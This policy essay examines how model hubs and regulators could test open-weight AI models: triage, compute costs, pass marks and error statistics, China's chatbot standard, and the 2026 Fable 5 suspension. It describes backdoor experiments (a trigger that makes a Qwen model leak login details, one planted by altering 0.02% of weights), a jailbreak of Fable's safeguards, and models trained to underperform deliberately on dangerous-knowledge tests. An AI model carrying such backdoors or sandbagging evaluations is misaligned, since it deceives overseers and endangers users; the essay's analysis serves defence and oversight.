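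Some uploads contain only an adapter, a small set of changes that users apply to another model. The hub would have to combine the adapter with that model before testing, and hold the upload if it could not identify the model.

### Sorting and testing

A hub can usually read the number of weights from a model's files, but it can't tell from them how much computing power the developer used to train the model. It therefore can't apply a legal threshold such as 10^26 operations without asking the developer. Otherwise, it would have to rely on signs such as the model's size, parent model and description, and the uploader's record.

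The hub could approve an exact copy of a tested model immediately and publish a small translation model after a file scan. A fine-tuned version of a capable model would get a short behavioural test. A large model with no known parent would be held for a full evaluation after its refusals are removed. Uploaders would soon learn these rules, and some would describe a weapons model as a translation tool, so the hub should also test a random sample of the models it considers low-risk.

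Free software can already run much of the testing. AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating language models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method of prompting the model and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the tasks and keeps a log. It can also run agents in isolated environments. A hub could use Inspect instead of writing its own software, but it would still need good tasks.

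On 1 December 2026, Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the suite includes risk definitions, tests and further training to correct weaknesses. The definitions cover 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses them in its safety index. The index tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests to show whether stronger safeguards make a model less useful.

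These tests suit a company that is choosing a chatbot and plans to keep its safeguards. They are less useful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. That decision calls for testing the model's capabilities in biology, chemistry and hacking with its refusals removed. A model that will not run in standard software should be marked "not tested", since otherwise an uploader could pass by supplying a broken file.

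Most models could go through these steps in minutes or hours. A person would examine models with high or confusing scores, and could ask the developer for information or order a longer test. For each published model, the hub could list the fingerprint of the files, the tests it ran and the date. If the hub also supplied this in a machine-readable form, a company could set its systems to refuse untested models instead of relying on someone to notice a tag.

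Publishing the scores themselves is riskier, because an attacker could use a public ranking of models by their knowledge of dangerous viruses to choose which one to download. The hub could publish the decision and share the detailed weapons scores only with the developer and the government.

After publication, the hub should test a model again if its weights change, but not if someone corrects a spelling mistake in its description. The hub should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested. If it compared each version only with the previous one, an uploader could add a dangerous ability in ten small steps without ever triggering a full test.

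Buytaert would give hubs a narrower job and leave testing to the models' creators, because they control training and release. This works well for a company such as Meta, which has its own evaluators, but badly for an anonymous user who has merged two models and may have neither the skill nor the money to test the result. In such cases, the hub may be the only organisation that can test the model before others download it.

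### How much computing it would take

Suppose users upload 10,000 models or new versions a day, and the hub runs a behavioural test on 5% of them. In each test the model generates one million tokens, enough for 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each. One processor generates 2,000 tokens a second.

500 tests × 1,000,000 tokens ÷ 2,000 tokens a second = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 processor-hours a day

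Three processors running day and night could do this. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, the computing would cost about $139 a day, or $51,000 a year.

The number of uploads is realistic for Hugging Face. Between January and August 2026, its public models increased from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*. That is a net gain of about 2,500 models a day. Protect AI's figures work out to about 3.2 versions per repository. If new models follow the same pattern and every version counts as an upload, the hub would receive about 7,900 uploads a day. Testing 5% of them would take 55 processor-hours a day.

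The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast with users creating new AI repositories* gives an older figure of one new repository every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day. The figure dates from when the hub passed one million models, and it counts datasets and small applications as well as models.

The other assumptions are less certain. A processor might generate 2,000 tokens a second from a model with a few billion weights when it answers many questions at once. Larger models run more slowly, and the calculation leaves out the time to copy and load each model. At the assumed speed, a test takes just over eight minutes, so a few minutes of loading would increase the cost noticeably. The hub could reduce the cost somewhat by not retesting identical files. Protect AI's service answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, at about 8 milliseconds each, presumably mostly by looking up stored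 results.

Human review would probably cost more than computing. If 3.7% of 2,500 new models a day needed review, the rate at which Protect AI found file problems, the hub would have about 92 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, these would take 31 hours, or roughly a working day for four people. Four reviewers at $100,000 a year each would cost about eight times as much as the computing. This estimate excludes reviewing doubtful results from behavioural tests.

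Agent tests of a very large model cost far more. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the tester needs at least 13 of them to hold the model and might use 16 in practice. If the tester sets ten hacking tasks and allows ten attempts at each, with 50 million tokens per attempt (the upper limit that AISI has used on harder tasks), the total budget is 5 billion tokens.

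If the 16 processors together handle 2,000 tokens a second, the tests will take 29 days and about 11,100 processor-hours, the same amount of computing as 160 days of the hub's short tests, and cost around $22,000. The real figure could be several times lower, because agents reread a lot of text, which takes less computing than generating it, and many attempts end early. Even so, a hub could afford agent tests for perhaps a few dozen models a year, not for 500 a day, so it would have to use the short test to pick the right models for agent testing.

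### Backdoors that a test may never trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called a trigger. Backdoors are a serious problem for automated testing because a model can answer every test question normally and still contain one.

Help Net Security describes two recent experiments. In one, the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into a small Qwen model, using a public dataset and one rented processor. When the researchers ran the model in OpenAI's coding software, the backdoor's trigger made it output a project's login details. They concluded that almost nothing a typical company runs today would detect such a backdoor.

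In the other, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe targeted the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. They planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of the model's weights. A change that small would probably leave the model looking almost identical to its parent, so a hub that approved close relatives of tested models without testing them would approve this one too. A hub can reasonably reuse a parent's capability scores for a close relative, but it shouldn't assume that the relative has no hidden behaviour.

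More questions would not help much. If the trigger is three words in a specific order, each chosen from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers. A hub that tried a million of them at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. Protect AI's scanner can detect some backdoors in a model's structure, but an attacker can use fine-tuning to hide one in the weights without changing the structure.

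This is why Microsoft and Nvidia put checking provenance, the record of where a model came from, ahead of testing behaviour. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," their paper says. If Alibaba signs a model and an attacker alters a copy, the signature no longer matches, so the hub can reject the copy in seconds without searching for a trigger.

The same check misses a backdoor that was already present when the publisher signed the files. It also doesn't catch an attacker who openly publishes an altered model as a new derivative and signs it with their own key. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries, and anyone along the way could add a backdoor. A hub could require a signed record of each step, but one missing signature would leave the rest of the chain in doubt.

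Microsoft and Nvidia therefore also recommend protections that stay in place after a company installs a model, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. In ProjectDiscovery's experiment, a model with no access to the login details could not have handed them over. A hub can't impose these protections on people who run models on their own computers, so it should avoid labels such as "safe" that suggest it has ruled out hidden behaviour.

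### Who should supply the tests

The hub is the easiest place to run short tests, because it receives the files first and controls when they become public. But if it used public tools, it would have trouble keeping the test questions secret. Anyone can download Model Risk Bench from GitHub, and a developer could train a model to do well on its tests, or to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge.

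Scanning companies are already connected to Hugging Face and have scanned millions of files. But their expertise is in malicious code, so they would have to hire different specialists to judge a model's knowledge of biology. They also sell protection against the dangers they report, which gives them a reason to report many. A hub that paid them would want fewer warnings if warnings drove users away.

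A government institute could write secret tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. The hub could send the model's files to the institute, which would run the tests on its own machines and reply only "publish" or "hold", so the questions would stay secret. The risk that someone steals the weights from government computers matters much less than with closed models, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway.

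An uploader could still work out what the test measures by submitting hundreds of slightly different versions of a model and seeing which ones the institute held. The institute could make this harder by regularly replacing some of its questions and limiting submissions per account, although a determined person could open more accounts.

The institute would also need to automate nearly everything. If only 1% of the 500 daily tests gave a doubtful result, its staff would have five cases a day, or 1,825 a year, far more than CAISI has handled so far. A sensible division of work would have the hub run public tests on the models it selects and send only the most capable ones to the institute for a secret automated test. Specialists would then review the handful that scored well on both tests. This would still miss a dangerous model that scored poorly on the hub's test, so the institute should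 choose some models itself.

### When the hub's owner also publishes models

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would create several conflicts of interest. Nvidia would own the hub, publish its own Nemotron models there, and sell many of the processors that run the tests. It also led the development of Model Risk Bench, a test suite to which Hugging Face and Cisco already contribute. The industry alliance behind the suite moved to the nonprofit Linux Foundation in September. That may give other companies more say, but the foundation would not control what Hugging Face publishes.

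Nvidia has reasons to favor both lenient and strict testing. As a chip seller, it gains from a hub that publishes almost everything, including its competitors' models. But a strict test that delayed a rival's launch by two weeks could help Nvidia's own Nemotron models. Alibaba already has a similar conflict at ModelScope, where it could test Qwen's competitors more severely than Qwen.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged to keep Hugging Face open to models, cloud services and computing platforms from across the industry, and not to require Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The pledge doesn't cover how long a model waits for a test or who decides borderline cases. A duty to test uploads would make control of the hub more valuable, which adds to the reasons for the Justice Department inquiry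 that NDTV reported.

A law could reduce the conflict of interest without forcing Nvidia to sell the hub. An outside body could test Nvidia's own models and decide borderline cases involving its competitors. The hub could also publish its waiting times for each large developer. If Nvidia's models waited two days on average and Alibaba's waited twelve, a regulator would have a reason to examine the individual decisions. The difference wouldn't prove bias, because Alibaba's models might be more capable and need longer tests.

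## Setting pass marks and estimating errors

After a test, someone has to decide from the scores whether to release the model. A regulator can set an absolute limit, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. It can also compare the model with models already available, or ask experts to weigh all the evidence.

An absolute limit works well for failures that testers can count and that each do limited harm, such as insulting replies from a chatbot. Developers know the limit in advance and can prepare for it. An absolute limit works less well for weapons knowledge, because nobody knows which score on a biology test corresponds to a real increase in danger.

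Comparison suits open-weight models because the regulator wants to know what publication would add, but a series of small increases can each pass. It also takes a lot of testing. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%.

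Expert judgement suits rare and severe risks, for which the evidence is usually mixed, as it was for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Developers find expert decisions harder to predict and contest, so the experts should have to give written reasons. A regulator can also combine the methods by using a fixed score to trigger an expert review.

### China's pass mark for chatbots

China has a numerical pass mark for public generative AI services. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 supports the security assessment and filing that providers complete before launch. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, according to the cover of the Chinese text, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), from China's market regulator, SAMR. The figures below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the final version by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

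The provider builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

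The standard's main text includes the 90% mark and the kinds of question a model must refuse. The sample sizes and the two refusal rates are only in an appendix of reference methods. CSET says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

The two refusal tests catch opposite mistakes. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the questions it should refuse but fail the test of questions it should answer. That second test includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

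The content test covers 31 risks. Seventeen concern breaches of "socialist core values" and discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information, need at least 20 each.

An average over so many subjects can hide a serious weakness. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on a risk with 50 questions. A model could answer all 25 unacceptably, do the same for three other risks of that size, and still score about 90% if it made no other mistakes. A regulator that cared most about a few risks, such as the promotion of terrorism, could set a separate pass mark for each.

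All 31 risks in the standard concern the content of a model's answers, so the standard does not measure dangerous capability. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens could pass by refusing to share it, while a much less capable one could fail for insulting people. The 10% allowance also makes sense only when each bad answer does limited harm, but an attacker may need only one correct set of instructions for a weapon.

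### What 300 clean trials show

If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if a tester sees none in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same limit.

That limit may be far too high for a popular service. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 1,000 is a harmful request of the kind tested. At a 1% failure rate, it would give 100 harmful answers a day. A chatbot that received only 50 such requests a day would give one harmful answer every two days, on average. A regulator could limit the expected number of failures a month, so that the permitted failure rate falls as use grows.

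Showing that failures are very rare takes a huge number of trials. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of a failure rate that an ordinary test would not reveal. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take about 3 million trials without a failure. The largest of eight public test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough to rule out rates above about 0.14% if none of them produces a failure.

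The usual 95% confidence level is only a convention. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, instead bases the number of trials on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that a model fails either 1% of the time, which is unacceptable, or 0.5%, which is acceptable, and considers the two equally likely. Each trial without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99 ÷ 0.995. After 300 such trials in a row, there is still an 18% chance that the model fails 1% of the time.

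If the regulator believes that releasing an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, it should wait until the odds that the model is unacceptable fall to 1 to 100. That takes 915 trials without a failure. If the two possible failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take 9,204.

A skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a testing team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If fixed prompts drew harmful output from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries, it would take about 4,400 clean results to match that. But if the team also succeeded against 90% of safe models, the regulator would learn nothing from its failure. Testers therefore need to try their methods on models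 whose abilities they already know.

Researchers are also looking for ways to measure rare failures with fewer test runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that typically showed no failures in 2,000 runs each, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer. Its method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's choice of words until failures become common, measures the failure rate at that point, and uses it to estimate the fine-tuned model's rate. The estimate depends on the failure rate changing predictably between the two points.

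*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses signals inside the model to search for the answers most likely to be harmful, then calculates a minimum for the true probability of harm. A high minimum could justify failing a model, but a low one could not justify passing it, because the true probability might be much higher. Both methods need more access than an ordinary user of a hosted model has, so they suit open-weight models best.

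### Why similar prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. To estimate how many independent trials a test is equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are.

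With 30 groups of ten prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 1% to about 1.9%. With 12 groups of 25 prompts, the limit rises to about 3.4%. These figures are approximations. For formal reports, Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the similarity directly.

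Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an early model, show why it matters whether failures are counted by prompt or by response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. It reported that four prompts (1.2%) produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, the model went wrong in about half of its responses. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, and Kaur concludes that readers can't work out the failure rate users would experience.

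The same caution applies to human testers. An expert who tries 100 variations of an attack, each based on the model's last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without the first expert's notes.

Even if test prompts are independent, their results are evidence only about similar requests. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, though, so the comparison does not show how well the test prompts represent requests from real attackers.

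### NIST's work on uncertainty

A model's score also depends on which questions the tester chose. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) presents a statistical method for dealing with this. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider population. A regulator usually needs the wider measure, because attackers will not limit themselves to the questions in the test.

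Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty from the results. On one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models. A regulator that sets a pass mark by asking experts how hard the questions look could therefore set it too high or too low.

The method also shows where more testing would help. The models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. They tended to get each question about simple tables consistently right or wrong, while their answers to the same logic question varied more. A tester who can afford 1,000 more trials should use them on new questions for the tables task, but could use more of them on repeated attempts for the logic task.

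NIST's draft guidance on automated tests recommends reporting scores with confidence intervals or standard errors, ExecutiveGov reports. These would matter for a pass mark like China's 90%. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% has about a 17% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 independent questions. A regulator could instead require 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, so a model would need to score about 91.5%. The 89% model would then almost never pass, but a model with a true rate of 91% would fail about 70% of the time instead of 12%. Only by asking more questions could the regulator both pass fewer models below the mark and fail fewer above it.

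### When most alarms are false

This problem is harder for a hub because very few uploads are dangerous. Suppose 50 of 10,000 uploads are dangerous, and an automated check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The check catches 45 of the 50 dangerous models, but it also flags 5% of the 9,950 harmless ones, or about 498. Only 8% of the 543 flagged models are dangerous, even though the check classifies about 95% of the 10,000 uploads correctly. If only 5 of the uploads were dangerous, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be.

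The hub can improve on this by sorting the uploads before the check, reviewing the flagged models afterwards, or both. Suppose the hub sorts the uploads, selects 1,000 for the check and publishes the rest, and that the 1,000 include 48 of the 50 dangerous models. Suppose also that human reviewers clear 95% of the harmless models they examine but also clear three dangerous ones.

| Procedure | Models held | Dangerous models held | Harmless models held | Dangerous models published |
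|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 543 | 45 (8%) | 498 | 5 |
| Sort, then check | 91 | 43 (47%) | 48 | 7 |
| Check, then review | 67 | 42 (63%) | 25 | 8 |
| Sort, check and review | 42 | 40 (95%) | 2 | 10 |

Each extra step lets the hub publish more harmless models, but also a few more dangerous ones. With all three steps, the hub holds back only two harmless models but publishes ten dangerous ones, twice as many as with the check alone. That might be acceptable for models that write spam, but probably not for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

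Sorting also determines whether the hub can staff human review. If 10,000 uploads arrive every day and each review takes one person a full day, the hub would need 543 reviewers without sorting and 91 with it. Even 91 specialists would be hard to find, so the hub would need either a stricter sorting step or a check with fewer false alarms.

False alarms are a practical problem for file scanners. JFrog found that other scanners on Hugging Face had marked a harmless test file as unsafe, although its name identified it as benign. JFrog (2025) claims that its own analysis removes more than 96% of other scanners' false alarms there. A second check that removed 96% would reduce the 498 false alarms in the example to about 20. But JFrog is advertising its own product, and the figure doesn't measure how many malicious files its scanner misses. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* acknowledges that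 some malicious models on Hugging Face are not marked dangerous.

If the hub held all 498 harmless models for five days each, the delays would total 2,490 days. Small uploaders would be hurt most. A large company can submit its model a week before the launch and assign someone to answer questions. A student might miss a deadline, and a volunteer who corrects a small fault might have to wait again for each new version. Some small uploaders would give up or move to a hub without the check.

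The false alarms would probably also cluster in certain fields. A harmless model for studying proteins or finding software flaws contains more knowledge of the tested subjects than a translation model does, so the check is more likely to flag it.

### Submitting until the model passes

A developer whose model fails can try again, so some models that should not pass will eventually pass by luck. The model with a true rate of 89% has a 17% chance of reaching 90% on its first attempt. If it takes the test five times, with new questions each time, it has about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

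The remedy is to combine the attempts. Over all 5,000 questions, the same model would have only about a 1% chance of averaging 90%. A developer that has fixed its model should be allowed to start over, but it should have to explain what it changed, and the examiner should keep the earlier results on file.

An uploader can make small changes to a dangerous model and submit it to a hub again under a new name. If the check catches each version 90% of the time, independently of the others, an uploader who submits seven versions has a 52% chance of publishing at least one. The hub should therefore compare new uploads with those it has rejected and treat close variants as further attempts to publish the same model.

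### Training on the test

China's standard leaves developers able to train their models on the test questions. It suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, and it does not appear to require a separate bank for the final assessment. Updating the questions monthly helps only if the new ones differ enough from the old ones.

Keeping test questions secret is the obvious remedy, but NIST's programme for testing models on unseen data is still small. By 24 July 2026, it had three tests, which covered quantum devices, genetic data and video, and it had results from only one model (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns that models may perform differently on new data and tasks.

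NIST plans to publish the programme's scores and to test models in the order they arrive. Both choices suit voluntary research better than a compulsory safety test. Developers could use published scores to adjust their next submission, and an urgent case could wait behind a trivial one. Instead of publishing scores, a regulator could tell a developer only whether its model passed and what kind of fault testers found.

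### Pass marks that go out of date

A fixed pass mark can become too strict or too lenient as technology advances. If a regulator holds back every model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, ordinary models may all reach that level within a year or two, and the rule will block products that add no danger. A safeguard test can become too easy because developers learn to stop the attacks it includes while attackers invent new ones.

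When the regulator replaces the questions, it also needs to adjust the pass mark, because a score of 90% means something different on harder questions. It can keep some old, secret questions in each new test and give both the old and new tests to the same models. Statistical methods like those of Keller and colleagues can then estimate how much harder the new questions are.

The regulator also has to check that the mark still corresponds to a real danger. It could define the danger as an ability, such as taking over an undefended company network without help, and have experts review every six months which score indicates that ability. If software companies have fixed the flaws that the tasks relied on, the experts could raise the mark and publish their reasons.

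## Acting on a failed test

When a model fails a test, officials can respond in at least six ways, from asking for a fix to taking the model off the market. A harsher response does more damage if the test was wrong, so it should require stronger evidence and give those affected a faster appeal. The table shows one way a law could match each response to a level of evidence and a speed of appeal.

| Response | Evidence it should need | Who could appeal |
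|---|---|---|
| Fix and retest | A failure that testers can repeat | The developer, to the testing agency |
| Staged release | A high capability score, and safeguards that few outsiders have attacked | The developer, to the agency |
| Restricted customers | A dangerous ability, and a way past the safeguards | The developer and excluded customers, to an independent panel |
| Delay | The same, plus a specific repair that needs the time | The developer, to a judge once a fixed period ends |
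| Prohibition | Clear evidence of a catastrophic risk that a ban would reduce | The developer, to a judge before the ban becomes permanent |
| Removal | The same, or serious misuse already under way | The developer, its customers and any hub, to a judge within days |

A delay should have a purpose because waiting doesn't make a model safer. A sixty-day delay is useful if software companies spend it fixing the flaws the model can exploit. Customers need their own right of appeal because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may choose not to appeal.

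Dries Buytaert proposes on dri.es that before a government prohibits a release, it should have clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that a block would reduce that danger instead of moving access to another country or website. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

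His second condition could prevent almost any block if foreign developers are close behind, since a similar model would soon appear anyway. A regulator could instead ask how many months a block would gain and what defenders could do in that time.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government went almost straight to removal. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use, on Tuesday 9 June, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check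 its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' disagreement about the trigger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that could help make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the underlying test results.

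Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly uses such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet it covered foreigners from everywhere and did not explain what military use it was meant to prevent, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

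Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. The letter restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. It stopped American users only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it came from an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his office had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Transformer describes CAISI's part in the decision as peripheral. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

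Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Commerce Department then eased the restriction in stages. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restriction after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

Fable 5 returned with new safeguards, and Anthropic said it would redirect blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that, according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the suspension is weaker. But this is Anthropic's account, and safeguards that are strong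 overall can still have one serious flaw.

Reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the order took effect on 12 June and that Commerce revoked it on 30 June, 18 days later. S&P Global describes a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a freeze of roughly three weeks. In July, after the order had ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

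| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 becomes public | |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and both models go offline | |
| 25 June | | News of the White House's request appears |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "certain trusted partners" | GPT-5.6 opens to a small group |
| 30 June | Commerce revokes the order | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 8 July | | News appears that the restriction has ended |

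### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The offices cited security concerns, but the press accounts mention neither a failed test nor a legal order.

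OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, to a small group. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. If Fortune is right, officials could veto individual customers, which is a much greater power than receiving a list.

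OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restriction, 12 days after the limited release. A White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no permission.

### Voluntary review backed by export controls

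Both episodes happened after President Trump signed the June order but before officials had finished the framework for carrying it out. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction. S&P Global reports that Kessler later told the House committee his office had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers bypassed the order's procedure. His remark supports MacCarthy's description of the review as voluntary in name only.

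Cooperation doesn't guarantee protection either. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the US and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Once a developer passes a review, a law could protect it from suspension over anything the testers had already considered. Commerce could still act on a newly discovered jailbreak, but it would have to explain what was new.

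Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Fable decision arbitrary because it came from neither a formal test nor an agreed threshold, though it accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. The best defence of Commerce's action is its speed, since a serious jailbreak can emerge days after launch, when pre-release testing has ended. A law could keep that speed by letting an emergency order take effect at once but expire after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The Fable order would then have needed a judge's approval by 15 June.

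Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) says the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. That law exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce revoked the order a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge little to decide.

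The suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could switch models off overnight, American AI companies would suffer too. Z.ai promoted its open-weight GLM-5.2 as usable across borders. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the model was released the day after the Fable order, though NIST gives the date as 16 June.

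### Where the copies of an open-weight model go

Commerce could suspend Fable 5 because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. If an open-weight model fails a test before upload, a hub can exercise similar control by keeping the files private. The developer could take the model to another hub, so a law would have to bind the developer as well.

Even a few days' delay in removing a model after upload makes a large difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss gets more than 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. If a hub removed an equally popular model after three days, users would already have downloaded it about 300,000 times. Removal would prevent 90% of the first month's downloads from the hub, but anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

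| Location of the copy | What an American ban could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Remove the model and its known derivatives | Altered copies under new names |
| Mirrors and file sharing | Make American hosts delete the files | Foreign servers and direct sharing between users |
| Private disks | Deter companies that fear penalties | Anyone willing to hide a copy |
| Foreign hubs, such as ModelScope | Put diplomatic or financial pressure on the owner | Downloads that the other country still allows |
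| American cloud companies | Remove the model from their catalogues | Copies that customers load onto rented machines |
| Foreign cloud companies | Threaten their access to American products or customers | Companies that don't need either |

Tony Peng objected that a ban would stop only lawful users. MacCarthy replied that American law can reach most hubs and cloud companies, and that a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would find it as unattractive as other dark-web services.

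The two men are mostly describing different users. According to The National Law Review, in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. People who use open-weight models through such a service don't need their own copies, and many would lose access as soon as the hosts complied with a ban. A criminal group with its own copy and computers would keep its access.

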